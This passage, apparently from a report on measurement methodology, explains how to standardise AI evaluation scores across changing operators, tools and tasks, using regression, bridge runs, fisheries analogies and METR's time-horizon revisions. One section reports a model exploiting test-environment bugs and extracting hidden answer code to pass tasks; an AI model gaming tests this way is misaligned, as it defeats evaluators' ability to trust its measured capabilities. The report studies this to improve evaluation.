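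The GAIA data included tasks that were always or never solved. A beta-binomial regression, which lets the chance of success vary between tasks, fitted these data better than an ordinary binomial one. The choice of regression greatly affects the error bars. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 50 tasks, always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest. If all 500 attempts were independent, the standard error of its 50% score would be 2.2 percentage points. But every attempt at a given task has the same result, so the evaluator has only 50 independent results, and the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is 7.1 points.

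Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for small datasets and say that its estimates remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per group. This helps when one run can cost hundreds of dollars, but stable estimates don't guarantee that the data contain the comparison the evaluator wants.

### Splitting a ratio of 4.5 into its causes

An evaluator tests model A with an old tool and later tests model B with a new one. Every cell gets the same number of hours. The table shows successes per hour.

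| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old tool | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Model B, new tool | | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The average is 0.15 for A and 0.675 for B, a raw ratio of 4.5. The model, the tool and one of the operators changed between the two tests.

Operator 2 took part in both, so differences between operators don't affect her ratio of 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. The remaining factor, 4.5/2.25 = 2, comes from replacing operator 1 with operator 3. The other cells agree with this. Operator 2 is twice as productive as operator 1 on A, and operator 3 is twice as productive as operator 2 on B, so the later pair is (2 + 4)/(1 + 2) = 2 times as productive as the earlier one.

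To separate the model from the tool, the evaluator adds one bridge run, a repeat test of an older model under new conditions. Operator 2 tests model A with the new tool and scores 0.30 an hour. The new tool therefore multiplies her yield by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and the change of model multiplies it by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5. The full split is:

**4.5 = 1.5 (model) × 1.5 (tool) × 2 (operators)**

An increase of 350% in the raw score shrinks to 50% for the model itself.

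This split assumes that the new tool helps both models equally. Nobody has tested B with the old tool, so the interaction is unknown. If operator 2 ran that test and scored 0.30, the assumption would hold. If she scored 0.40, the new tool would have improved B's score by only 12.5%, and B would score 2 times as high as A with the old tool but 1.5 times as high with the new one.

The example also ignores noise in the rates. With 20 hours per cell, the model's factor of 1.5 would come from 9 successes against 6. Assuming Poisson counts, the 95% interval for that factor would run from about 0.5 to 4.2. With 200 hours per cell, it would still run from 1.1 to 2.1. One bridge run makes the split possible, but estimating it precisely requires many successes in the cells being compared.

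### What happens without the bridge run

Without the bridge run, the data determine only the product of the model and tool factors, 2.25. Factors of 1.5 and 1.5 fit perfectly, but so do 2.25 and 1, or 1 and 2.25. A regression with fixed effects for both will usually drop one of them or print a missing value, so the evaluator at least notices the problem.

A mixed-effects regression can hide the confounding between AI model and tool. Suppose the evaluator treats the AI model as a fixed effect and the tools as random draws from a distribution centred on zero. No tool effect fits the data better than any other, so the regression estimates the tool effect as zero, the centre of the distribution. Zero on the log scale is a factor of 1, so the regression attributes the whole 2.25 to the AI model. If the evaluator instead gives the AI model and the tool the same zero-centred distribution, the regression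 splits the 2.25 evenly into 1.5 and 1.5. That split is correct here only because the two true effects happen to be equal.

The error bars are not very reliable, because they depend on how large the evaluator assumed tool effects to be. Even with unlimited hours, an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 for the tools gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 3.0 for the model factor, which looks precise but excludes the true value of 1.5. With an assumed standard deviation of 1, the interval runs from 0.14 to 36. A Bayesian regression can estimate that standard deviation from the data when there are many tools, but not when there are only two and they always changed along with the model.

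When vessels were fitted as fixed effects in Candy's toothfish data, two of them were completely confounded with the fishing year, and the software returned missing values for them. Setting their effects to zero made the estimates for the early seasons far too small. The mixed model avoided this, which Candy counts as a reason to prefer it. One of those early seasons, 1987, had only one vessel.

Candy's argument depends on the vessels being random draws. If an unknown vessel is as likely to be good as bad, and vessels differ with a standard deviation of 0.25, then a season with one vessel still gives some information about the stock that year. The vessel's ability adds uncertainty of roughly a factor of 1.6 in either direction. A mixed model is reasonable here if chance decided which vessel fished in which season. It's much harder to defend for a red team whose manager chose the operator,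 or for a tool that the evaluator bought because it suited the new model.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for leaderboards that rank AI systems on multi-step tasks. It separates three questions: whether a chain of shared tests connects the conditions, whether the design can tell two effects apart at all, and whether there are enough data to estimate them precisely. A Bayesian regression can give an answer even when the design fails on the first two. The paper warns that prior assumptions can stabilise weak estimates but can't replace missing comparisons.

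A chain of shared tests is enough when only two factors vary, such as models and scaffolds, but it may not be enough with three. In the example, operator 2 connects both models, both tools and the other operators, but the model and tool effects can't be separated without the bridge run. Hardy and colleagues' more general rule is that separating two sources of variation requires pairs of runs that share one source without always sharing the other. Before the bridge run, any two runs on the same model also used the same tool. Afterwards, operator 2 had two runs on model A that used different tools.

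Evaluators can check their design before collecting any results:

1. List the planned cells and fit the equation to made-up scores, with fixed effects for every model, operator and tool. A missing coefficient shows that some effects can't be separated.
2. Generate scores from known effects, such as the factors of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 above, and see whether the intended mixed model recovers them.
3. Repeat the fit with much wider and much narrower assumptions about the random effects. If the model's estimate or interval changes greatly, the assumptions are doing most of the work.

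### Converting the fit to a reference condition

Once the regression has separated the effects, the evaluator can predict what every model would score under the same conditions. Hoyle and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call "predict-then-aggregate". For AI tests, it has four steps:

1. Choose the reference condition, including the operators, tools, tasks and budget, and the weight of each.
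2. Use the regression to predict every model's score in every cell of that mix, including cells that nobody tested.
3. Average each model's predictions with the chosen weights.
4. Calculate the uncertainty of the averages, allowing for the fact that the predictions share estimated effects and so tend to be wrong together.

In the example with the bridge run, suppose the reference condition is the new tool with equal hours from all three operators. If there is no interaction, the predicted successes per hour are as follows.

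| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.525 |

The evaluator measured only three of these six cells. B's standardised score is 1.5 times A's, and the ratio would be the same with the old tool, because without interactions a change of reference condition multiplies both scores by the same factor.

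If there is an interaction, the ratio depends on the reference condition. Suppose operator 2 had scored 0.40 on B with the old tool. B's score would then be 2 times A's if the reference condition used only the old tool, 1.5 times with only the new tool, and 1.7 times with an equal mix. No single figure is the correct one, so the evaluator has to choose the mix before seeing the results, and publish it. Maunder and Punt mention a useful check from fisheries, which is to repeat the prediction with the other variables at their highest and lowest values.

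Standardised success rates need extra care because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose model B has 2.7 times the odds of model A, a difference of 1 in log-odds. An operator who succeeds 5% of the time on A would succeed 12.5% of the time on B, a gap of 7.5 points. For operators who succeed 50% and 80% of the time on A, the rates on B are 73% and 92%, which are gaps of 23 and 12 points. Hoyle and colleagues found that a poor choice of reference level can shrink the variation in an index. They recommend shifting the log-odds so that the average prediction matches the average rate in the data. Evaluators should also convert each prediction to a percentage before averaging.

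The wording of the reference condition also matters for counts. In Candy's equation, the average catch over all vessels is e^(τ²/2) times the catch of a vessel with an effect of zero. With τ at 0.25, the average is only 3% higher. If AI operators vary more, with τ at 1, the average count over all operators is 65% higher than the typical operator's count. The ratio between models stays the same, but anyone comparing two published scores needs to know whether each evaluator used the average or the typical operator.

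#### Which effects to remove

Only some of the factors that change a score are nuisance factors. Hoyle and colleagues separate variables that affect how easily fishers catch fish from those that affect how many fish there are. The analyst should hold the first kind at a reference level and let the second kind vary. In their example, a stock shrinks as the sea warms, and an analyst who holds temperature constant will hide the decline.

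An AI evaluator could make the same mistake with reasoning tokens. If a new model solves more tasks because it reasons for longer, adjusting for the number of tokens removes part of its improvement. That adjustment is right for a score per token but not for a score per expert hour. Because the choice depends on what the score is meant to measure, the evaluator should write down whether each variable belongs to the system or to the test. When this is unclear, Hoyle and colleagues suggest calculating the index with and without adjusting for the variable.

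They also warn that the calculated error of a standardised index usually understates the uncertainty, because nearby catches depend on each other and vessels share information, so they treat it as a minimum. Red-teamers who exchange tips would make their scores depend on each other in the same way.

### Ranking models or ranking systems

Hardy and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to find out how well leaderboards separate models from scaffolds. Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They used logistic regression to split the variation in whether runs solved their tasks into random effects of the task, the model, the scaffold and their interactions.

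They then calculated a reliability between 0 and 1 for each benchmark. It is the share of the variation between models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models:

**reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))**

M is the variance between models, MT and MS are the variances of the model's interactions with tasks and scaffolds, and R is the remaining noise. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. The average effect of a scaffold doesn't appear, because it raises or lowers every model's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

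Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Model rankings were less reliable because a model that does well in only one scaffold is still part of a good system, but that result is weaker evidence of how the model would do in other scaffolds. On GAIA, where Starace also found that the leading model changed with the scaffold, reliability was 0.99 for systems and 0.32 for models.

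Across the nine benchmarks, even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. A larger t shrinks only the task and noise terms in the formula, so the MS term still limits reliability, to about 0.33 on GAIA. Doubling the number of scaffolds would halve the MS term and raise that limit to about 0.49, if the new scaffolds were similar in kind to the old ones.

For claims about general ability, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set. These figures exclude the cost of setting up each benchmark, and they depend on which models are compared, because very similar models would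 be harder to rank.

The study also offers some evidence that standardised rankings are better than raw ones. Hardy and colleagues compared both with results on four benchmarks they had left out of the regression. The standardised ranking had an average correlation of 0.79 with those results, compared with 0.46 for the ranking by plain average score, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The standardised ranking did better on all four benchmarks, which is encouraging, but each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models and none was statistically conclusive on its own. The true gain could be much smaller than the difference between these averages.

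A ranking can also be reliable when the scores behind it are not. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark. Per-effort scores are usually meant as quantities, such as dollars per breach, so they are probably less trustworthy than the reliability of their ranking suggests.

### Too few operators

Pooling operators in the regression requires a good estimate of how much they differ, and four operators are too few to provide one. Even if the evaluator could measure each person's skill perfectly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, compared with 0.7 to 1.7 times for 13 operators. Hoyle and colleagues similarly consider random effects useful for factors with more than 12 levels, such as vessels, but of limited use for factors with few levels, such as types of bait.

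Even when a factor has many levels, its effect is hard to estimate if few of them appear on more than one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues had 13 scaffolds, but 11 of them appeared on only one benchmark. They estimated almost the same standard deviation for scaffolds (0.79) as for models (0.78), but the 95% interval was much wider for scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74) than for models (0.52 to 1.07). The data are therefore consistent with scaffolds barely affecting scores on average, or affecting them more than the model does.

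Most AI evaluations have fewer than a dozen human operators, so fixed effects are often the safer choice, and they lose little precision in a full rotation. If the evaluator needs random effects to cope with gaps in the design, a Bayesian regression with a stated prior for τ is better than a model that relies on a single poor estimate of τ, provided the evaluator also reports how the results change under other priors.

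Random effects also assume that the operators form one roughly bell-shaped group. If a team has both experts and crowdworkers, partial pooling would pull the experts down towards an average that fits neither group. Adding a separate term for each group, with individual effects around it, solves this. Hoyle and colleagues warn of a similar problem in fleets where the vessels that join are better than those that leave. They suggest adding structure to the random effects or using fixed effects instead.

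### Operators chosen by difficulty

Partial pooling also assumes that operators' skills are unrelated to the systems they test. Managers break this assumption when they give their best operators the hardest systems, as in the earlier example where a true ratio of 3 appeared as 1.5.

A mixed model doesn't fully correct this error. It combines within-operator comparisons, where the same person tested both systems, with between-operator comparisons, where different people tested each one. Only the between-operator comparisons contain the bias. If the within-operator comparisons give a ratio of 3, the between-operator comparisons give 1.5, and the regression weights them 70% to 30% on the log scale, the combined ratio is 2.4. More hours per operator shift the weight towards the within-operator comparisons, whereas short tests by many people leave much of the bias in place.

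The simplest check is to fit the regression twice, first with operators as random effects and then as fixed effects. The fixed-effects fit compares models only within each operator. If the models' scores differ between the two fits by more than chance would explain, the assignment of operators probably caused the difference, and the evaluator should report the fixed-effects result. The check is weak in small studies, because the fixed-effects estimates may be too noisy to reveal even a large bias.

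The evaluator can keep the random effects by adding group means to the regression. These are the shares of each operator's hours spent on each model, with one model left out because the shares sum to 1. In a linear regression, the estimated model effects then come from comparisons within operators, and this holds approximately in the count and logistic versions. The coefficients on the shares show whether operators who spent more time on a system were better or worse than their colleagues. For example, if operators who spent more time on the hardened system also found more flaws wherever they worked, the manager had sent the strongest people there. The method adds a term for every model but one, so it needs clearly more operators than models.

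Neither check works if each operator tested only one system. The random-effects fit will still produce a complete set of scores, but they all rest on the assumption that the manager assigned people regardless of skill. The evaluator should then either publish the raw scores, labelled by condition, or have at least one operator test a second system before publishing a standardised comparison.

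## Telling drift apart from real capability change

An evaluator comparing this year's scores with last year's has to know how much the test conditions changed. Some changes are recorded, such as a new scaffold. Others happen gradually as operators gain practice and attacks circulate, and these can look exactly like a change in the models.

Small monthly changes add up quickly. If a red team's efficiency grows by 5% a month, its yield score, in flaws found per hour, rises by about 80% in a year (1.05^12 ≈ 1.8), even if the model hasn't changed. The model's resistance score falls by 44% over the same year.

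Drift can also hide a real change. Suppose a safeguard becomes three times harder to break over a year while attackers become three times faster. A search that took 6 hours at the start of the year still takes 6 × 3/3 = 6 hours at the end, so the resistance score stays flat. The score is an accurate measure of how long an attack takes. But a manager who used it to judge the safeguard team's work might cut the team's budget, even though the search would take only 2 hours without that work.

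### Where drift comes from

Practice and better tools usually make a team more efficient, but a team can also become less efficient. If its best tester leaves, every system it examines afterwards will look better defended.

Published attacks mostly affect the older models they were written for, as in AISI's 10-minute result. Developers block the attacks they read about, so an evaluator who uses only published attacks may become less efficient against newer models and more efficient against older ones.

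Evaluators also revise their tasks and graders. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology. If an evaluator replaced a judge like that with one that misses 11%, the measured success rate would rise from 40% to 53% even if the true rate stayed at 60%. This kind of drift is the easiest to correct, because an evaluator who has kept the old transcripts can run the new judge on them without retesting any model.

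When test items leak into training data, they raise the scores of models trained after the leak but not of earlier models, so the error looks like progress from one generation to the next.

Finally, a company can change a hosted model or its safeguards without changing the model's name. A simple check is to send the same prompts every month. If a model refuses 60% of 500 prompts one month and 70% the next, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The check could still miss a fix that blocks only one attack.

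### Why regression alone can't separate them

Suppose an evaluator tests each model on its release day, using the newest tools and the same team. A regression for the yield score, in flaws found per hour, might be:

**log(yield) = a + b × release date + c × tool date + d × operator experience**

All three variables increase by one month every month, so if yields grow by 5% a month, the data determine only the sum b + c + d, which is about 0.049 (the natural logarithm of 1.05). The number of findable flaws in new models may have grown by 5% a month while nothing else changed. Or the tools may have improved by 8% a month while the number of findable flaws fell by nearly 3% a month. Both explanations fit every data point equally well, even though the models' defences got worse in the first case and better in the second.

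In practice, the dates rarely match perfectly, so the software will return estimates, but they will be very imprecise. If release date and tool date have a correlation of 0.98, the standard errors of their effects are about five times as large as if the two were uncorrelated, and the evaluator needs about 25 times as much data for the same precision. The estimates also depend heavily on the few occasions when the dates diverged. If the team updated its tools late on two occasions, any peculiarity of the models it tested in those weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the tools.

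Retesting an old model separates drift from real capability change. The tools and the operators' experience will have changed since the first test, so if the model itself is the same, any lasting change in its score comes from the test conditions. The retest doesn't show how much of that change came from tools and how much from practice, but an evaluator measuring the trend across models needs only the total.

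### Technology creep in a fishing fleet

Fisheries scientists have the same problem when vessels improve while the fish stock changes. Tidd's *Effective fishing effort indicators and their application to spatial management* analysed landings of sole and plaice by English beam trawlers in the North Sea from 1997 to 2007. The regression included a term for each year to capture changes in technology or fish abundance, but a single term can't be used to separate the two.

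Tidd also let each vessel's effect vary from year to year, and interpreted this variation as technological creep. This regression fitted much better than one with constant vessel effects. However, the random effects are centred on zero, so they mainly show which vessels improved relative to the rest of the fleet. If every vessel had installed the same better equipment in the same year, the year term would have absorbed most of the gain.

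To measure the whole fleet's efficiency, Tidd divided its catch rate by an index from a survey vessel that scientists had used consistently throughout the period. If the fleet's catch per hour rises by 20% while the survey index rises by 10%, the fleet's efficiency has risen by about 9% (1.2/1.1 ≈ 1.09).

By this measure, efficiency rose by 0.6% a year for sole and fell by 6.2% a year for plaice. Over ten years, those rates would compound to a 6% gain for sole and a 47% loss for plaice. Tidd attributes the changes to targeting, fuel costs and regulations. Dutch owners had taken over the fleet, and their skippers generally went after sole, which sold for more and lived closer to the home port. An analyst who assumed that technology always makes fleets more efficient would have corrected the plaice figures in the wrong direction.

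A red team that moves its attention from biology to cyberattacks could show the same pattern, so evaluators should measure drift separately in each domain. Their closest equivalent to a fisheries survey vessel is an automated attacker that is kept unchanged. It is less dependable than a survey vessel because developers can block a known attacker.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress regularly tests samples of American pupils. Its reading results for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds fell so sharply between 1984 and 1986 that the people running the assessment doubted the figures. Beaton and Zwick (1990) investigated the fall in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Many of the questions were the same in both years, but the assessment had changed their order, the material around them, the timing and the layout.

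In the 1988 assessment, one random group of pupils received 1984-style booklets and another received 1986-style booklets. The difference in scores between the groups was large enough to account for much of the fall. Beaton and Zwick concluded that anyone who wants to measure change should keep the measure the same.

The changes to the booklets had all seemed unlikely to matter much, which is a good reason for AI evaluators to test the effect of revisions that seem harmless. The 1988 study also used new pupils in each round, so nobody remembered the questions from the previous one, an advantage that red teams usually lack.

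### Bridge runs

Evaluators can do something similar with a bridge run. Here, "kit" means the operators, tools and known attacks available at a given date. Suppose model A took 4 hours to break with last year's kit, and model B takes 6 hours with this year's. The raw ratio of 1.5 suggests that B is only somewhat better defended. The team then attacks A again with this year's kit and needs 2 hours.

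| | Old kit | New kit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Model B | Not tested | 6 hours |

The new kit is 4/2 = 2 times as fast as the old one. With the new kit, B takes 6/2 = 3 times as long to break as A, so the standardised ratio is 3, not 1.5. If the new kit speeds up work on B as much as it does on A, B's score on the old scale would be 6 × 2 = 12 hours.

Each of these times should be an average over many searches. If each came from a single search with a constant chance of success, the 95% interval for the kit's factor of 2 would run from about 0.05 to 78. With 50 successes under each kit, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 3.0, but collecting them would take 300 hours. The evaluator would have to spend 200 of those hours on searches with the old kit before giving it up.

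The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose at least two bridge models of different difficulty before any change is due. Host at least one of them, so that no company can alter or withdraw it.
2. When the kit, the tasks or the judge changes, test the bridge models again in the same weeks as the new model. Mix the order of the tests and keep the budget and the success rule the same.
3. If several things change at once and their separate effects matter, add runs in which only one of them changes.
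4. For each bridge model, take the logarithm of the new score divided by the old one. The average of these logarithms gives the link factor, which converts scores from one set of conditions to the other. If the bridge models disagree by more than chance would explain, no single factor will do.
5. Publish the original scores next to the converted ones, with the link factor and its interval.

#### When the bridge run misleads

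A bridge run measures the kit correctly only if nothing else has made model A easier to break. But by the time of the repeat test, other people may have published attacks on A, and the operators remember what worked last year. Suppose the new kit is only 1.25 times as fast as the old one on an unfamiliar system. Breaking A should then take 4/1.25 = 3.2 hours, and the rest of the drop to 2 hours comes from memory and published attacks. The correct ratio is 6/3.2 ≈ 1.9, so the bridge run's ratio of 3 makes B look 60% better relative to A than it is.

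The 2-hour figure is still the right measure of how exposed A is today. But B may not have become easier to break by the same factor, because attacks written for A may not work on it.

If operators who never worked on A do the repeat test, their memory of it can't affect the result, but published attacks still can. To control for those, the evaluator can keep a private bridge model whose safeguards no outsider has seen. Such a model may not closely resemble commercial systems, so it's safer to use it together with a public one. If the public model's speed-up is much larger than the private model's, published attacks are a likely cause.

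If the old kit is software, the evaluator can also run it on model B. But B's developer has probably blocked some of the kit's attacks, so B will look harder to break than it would with equally good attacks that the developer hadn't seen. A result of 12 hours would again give a ratio of 12/4 = 3, but this agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both comparisons tend to overstate B's improvement.

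Ability tests without human operators are less exposed to the memory problem, since a model with fixed weights and a fresh context keeps nothing from its last test. But rerunning an older model does not correct for leaked test items if that model was trained before the leak. Its score will stay the same, so the link factor will be 1 and the newer model's inflated score will not be adjusted. Comparing results on private and public tasks is more likely to reveal the leak.

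#### Errors along a chain

Companies retire old models, and those that remain available may become too easy to be useful. A long series therefore needs a chain of models, in which A links the first year to the second, B links the second to the third, and so on.

Suppose each link has a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale. If the errors are independent, four links have a combined standard error of 0.2 × √4 = 0.4. The 95% range is then a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 in either direction, so if the measured improvement is fivefold, the true improvement could be from 2.3-fold to 11-fold. This range is optimistic for human red-teaming, because an error of 0.2 per link requires about 50 successes with each kit.

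A consistent bias accumulates across links faster than random error. If operators' memories add 0.2 (in natural log units) to every link, eight links exaggerate the improvement by a factor of e^1.6 ≈ 5. Random errors of the same size would give a 95% range of about a factor of 3 in either direction. More runs per link would reduce only the random error.

Keeping one model in every round helps because it links the first year directly to the last. With an error of 0.2, that link is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. Operators also know this model best because it stays longest, so a large gap between the direct result and the one chained from round to round is a reason to check both for bias.

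### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are an unusually well-documented example of an AI score series whose measure has changed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a human expert would take. Because the hours are the expert's and not time spent testing the model, the horizon isn't strictly a per-effort score, but changes in tasks, software and scoring affect it in the same ways. The tools may change too, because METR chooses a scaffold for each new model, although its comparison of scaffolds found no significant gain from the specialised ones.

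#### New tasks and new software

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also altered 53 of the tasks it kept and moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which AISI had developed. To see how the change of software affected the results, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. The table shows the models' time horizons in minutes.

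| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Averaging the logarithms gives a link factor of 0.94, with a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 1.31. There is no sign of a large average shift, but five models are too few to rule out one of 30% in either direction. A more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the scaffold mattered somewhat for those two. On the new suite, the three models METR ran in both programs had almost the same horizons in each.

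METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 26 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (138 minutes against 5.4) to 61 times (214 against 3.5). No single link factor could have converted the old series, because the ratio of new to old estimates was 0.65 for that version of GPT-4 and 1.55 for GPT-5.

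These revisions made the trend steeper. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates (4.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days by the new ones (6.9-fold). The confidence intervals overlap, but METR notes that they allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Fitting both sets of results on the 102 tasks that carried over unaltered would be a useful further check.

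The set of models also changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed major scaffold changes. For the full period since 2019, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models, and again found a doubling time of 196 days. But the new suite lowered both GPT-4 estimates, and if it would also have lowered those for the three earlier models, a fully remeasured series would rise faster.

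#### A correction to the curve

METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

**log-odds of success = β × (log of the time horizon − log of the task length)**

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained in March that its software had wrongly penalised steep curves. The mistake tended to make strong models' horizons too long and weak models' too short, which exaggerated progress. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

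The slope, β, matters most for strong models because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that these models fail. Suppose a model solves 70% of 8-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of 0.85. With a β of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 × e^0.85 ≈ 19 hours, and with a β of 0.8, at about 23 hours. In an experiment with real data, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

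METR could correct every model's estimate at once, without rerunning retired models, because it had kept the raw results. Raw results also let an evaluator compare a model's performance on public and private tasks. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about 7 hours.

A leak probably doesn't explain the difference, even though almost all of it came from the suite's five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those five. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

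Scores can drift without any change to the procedure. Task lengths are based on noisy human times, and the longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates. METR found little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, correcting for this bias might lower the standard estimate by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of the size. The bias grows as models' horizons approach the longest tasks, so progress can seem to speed up even when the tasks and formula stay the same.

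Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors had already warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the figures. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

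#### Three horizons for one model

The scoring rule made an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that a task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

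| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. If cheating counts as success, its time horizon is more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

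A bridge run on an older model wouldn't settle which rule to use. If that model never cheated, all three rules would give it the same horizon, so the link factor between them would be 1, however much their results differed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of cheating can also drift, since METR believes that it depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks. Detection can drift too, because automated searches and manual checks flag suspicious runs for several reviewers to examine. If this process gets better at catching cheating, later models will receive more failures for the same behaviour.

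Each scoring rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how much work a model completes without cheating, but it may understate ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. To measure ability, an evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the task on every model in the trend, including the older ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make the estimates for strong models depend less on the shape of the curve. The open-ended tasks require abilities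 that may improve at a different pace. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these useful. If a series moved from mostly coding tasks to a mix of coding and judgement, it would no longer measure the same thing, and no link factor could correct for that. Separate series for the two kinds of task would keep the older trend intact.

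## Checking the standardised trend and reporting it

Nobody knows the true trend, so an evaluator can't check a standardised trend against it. But the evaluator can test the method on cases where the answer is known, and then see how easily the result from the real data changes.

### Simulated data with a known trend

Fisheries scientists test standardisation methods on simulated fleets. They invent a fish stock whose size they know in every year, simulate vessels that fish it, standardise the catches and compare the result with the invented stock. An AI evaluator can do the same:

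1. Keep the real design, with the same models, operators, tools and hours in each cell.
2. Choose a true trend, such as no change at all, and generate successes from it.
3. Add problems that the real data may have, such as operators who speed up with practice or a manager who sends the best people to the hardest systems.
4. Standardise the simulated scores exactly like the real ones, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
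5. Count how often the 95% interval contains the true trend. A sound method should manage this about 950 times, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 14.

The third step matters most. If the simulated scores come from the same equation that the evaluator fits, the method will pass even when that equation describes real testers badly. For example, the evaluator could simulate a flat true trend with operators who become 2% faster every month, then fit a regression that leaves out practice. Without bridge runs, the standardised yield score will rise by about 27% over the year (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27). This shows that practice alone could produce a rise of that size in the real scores.

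### A comparison that should show no change

Simulations reveal only the problems the evaluator thought of, but testing the same model twice under an unchanged setup can reveal others. Unlike in a bridge run, nothing changes on purpose, so the standardised ratio should be 1. If the ratio clearly differs from 1, something changed that nobody recorded.

Because human operators remember the first test, the check works best with an automated attacker or an ability test, on a model that the evaluator hosts. The test environment also needs a full reset between runs. Otherwise, the second test in a pair could look cheaper only because the model used progress left over from the first. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier on the same system.

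Passing the check means little if there are few successes. With 50 successes in each test, the 95% interval is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a 30% shift would probably go unnoticed. Repeating the check in every round makes it more sensitive. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it generally runs a baseline model alongside each new one. The baseline's scores could serve as a running check, but only where the settings stay the same. Irregular often varies them between experiments, so it would need a small block of runs with permanently fixed settings.

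The evaluator can also do this check without new runs by taking one model's results from one round, randomly splitting the tasks into "before" and "after" groups, and running the full analysis. About 5% of such splits should show a significant difference. In the earlier example of 50 tasks, half always solved and half never, an analysis that treated all 500 attempts as independent would show a significant difference in 57% of splits.

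### Leaving out one operator or tool at a time

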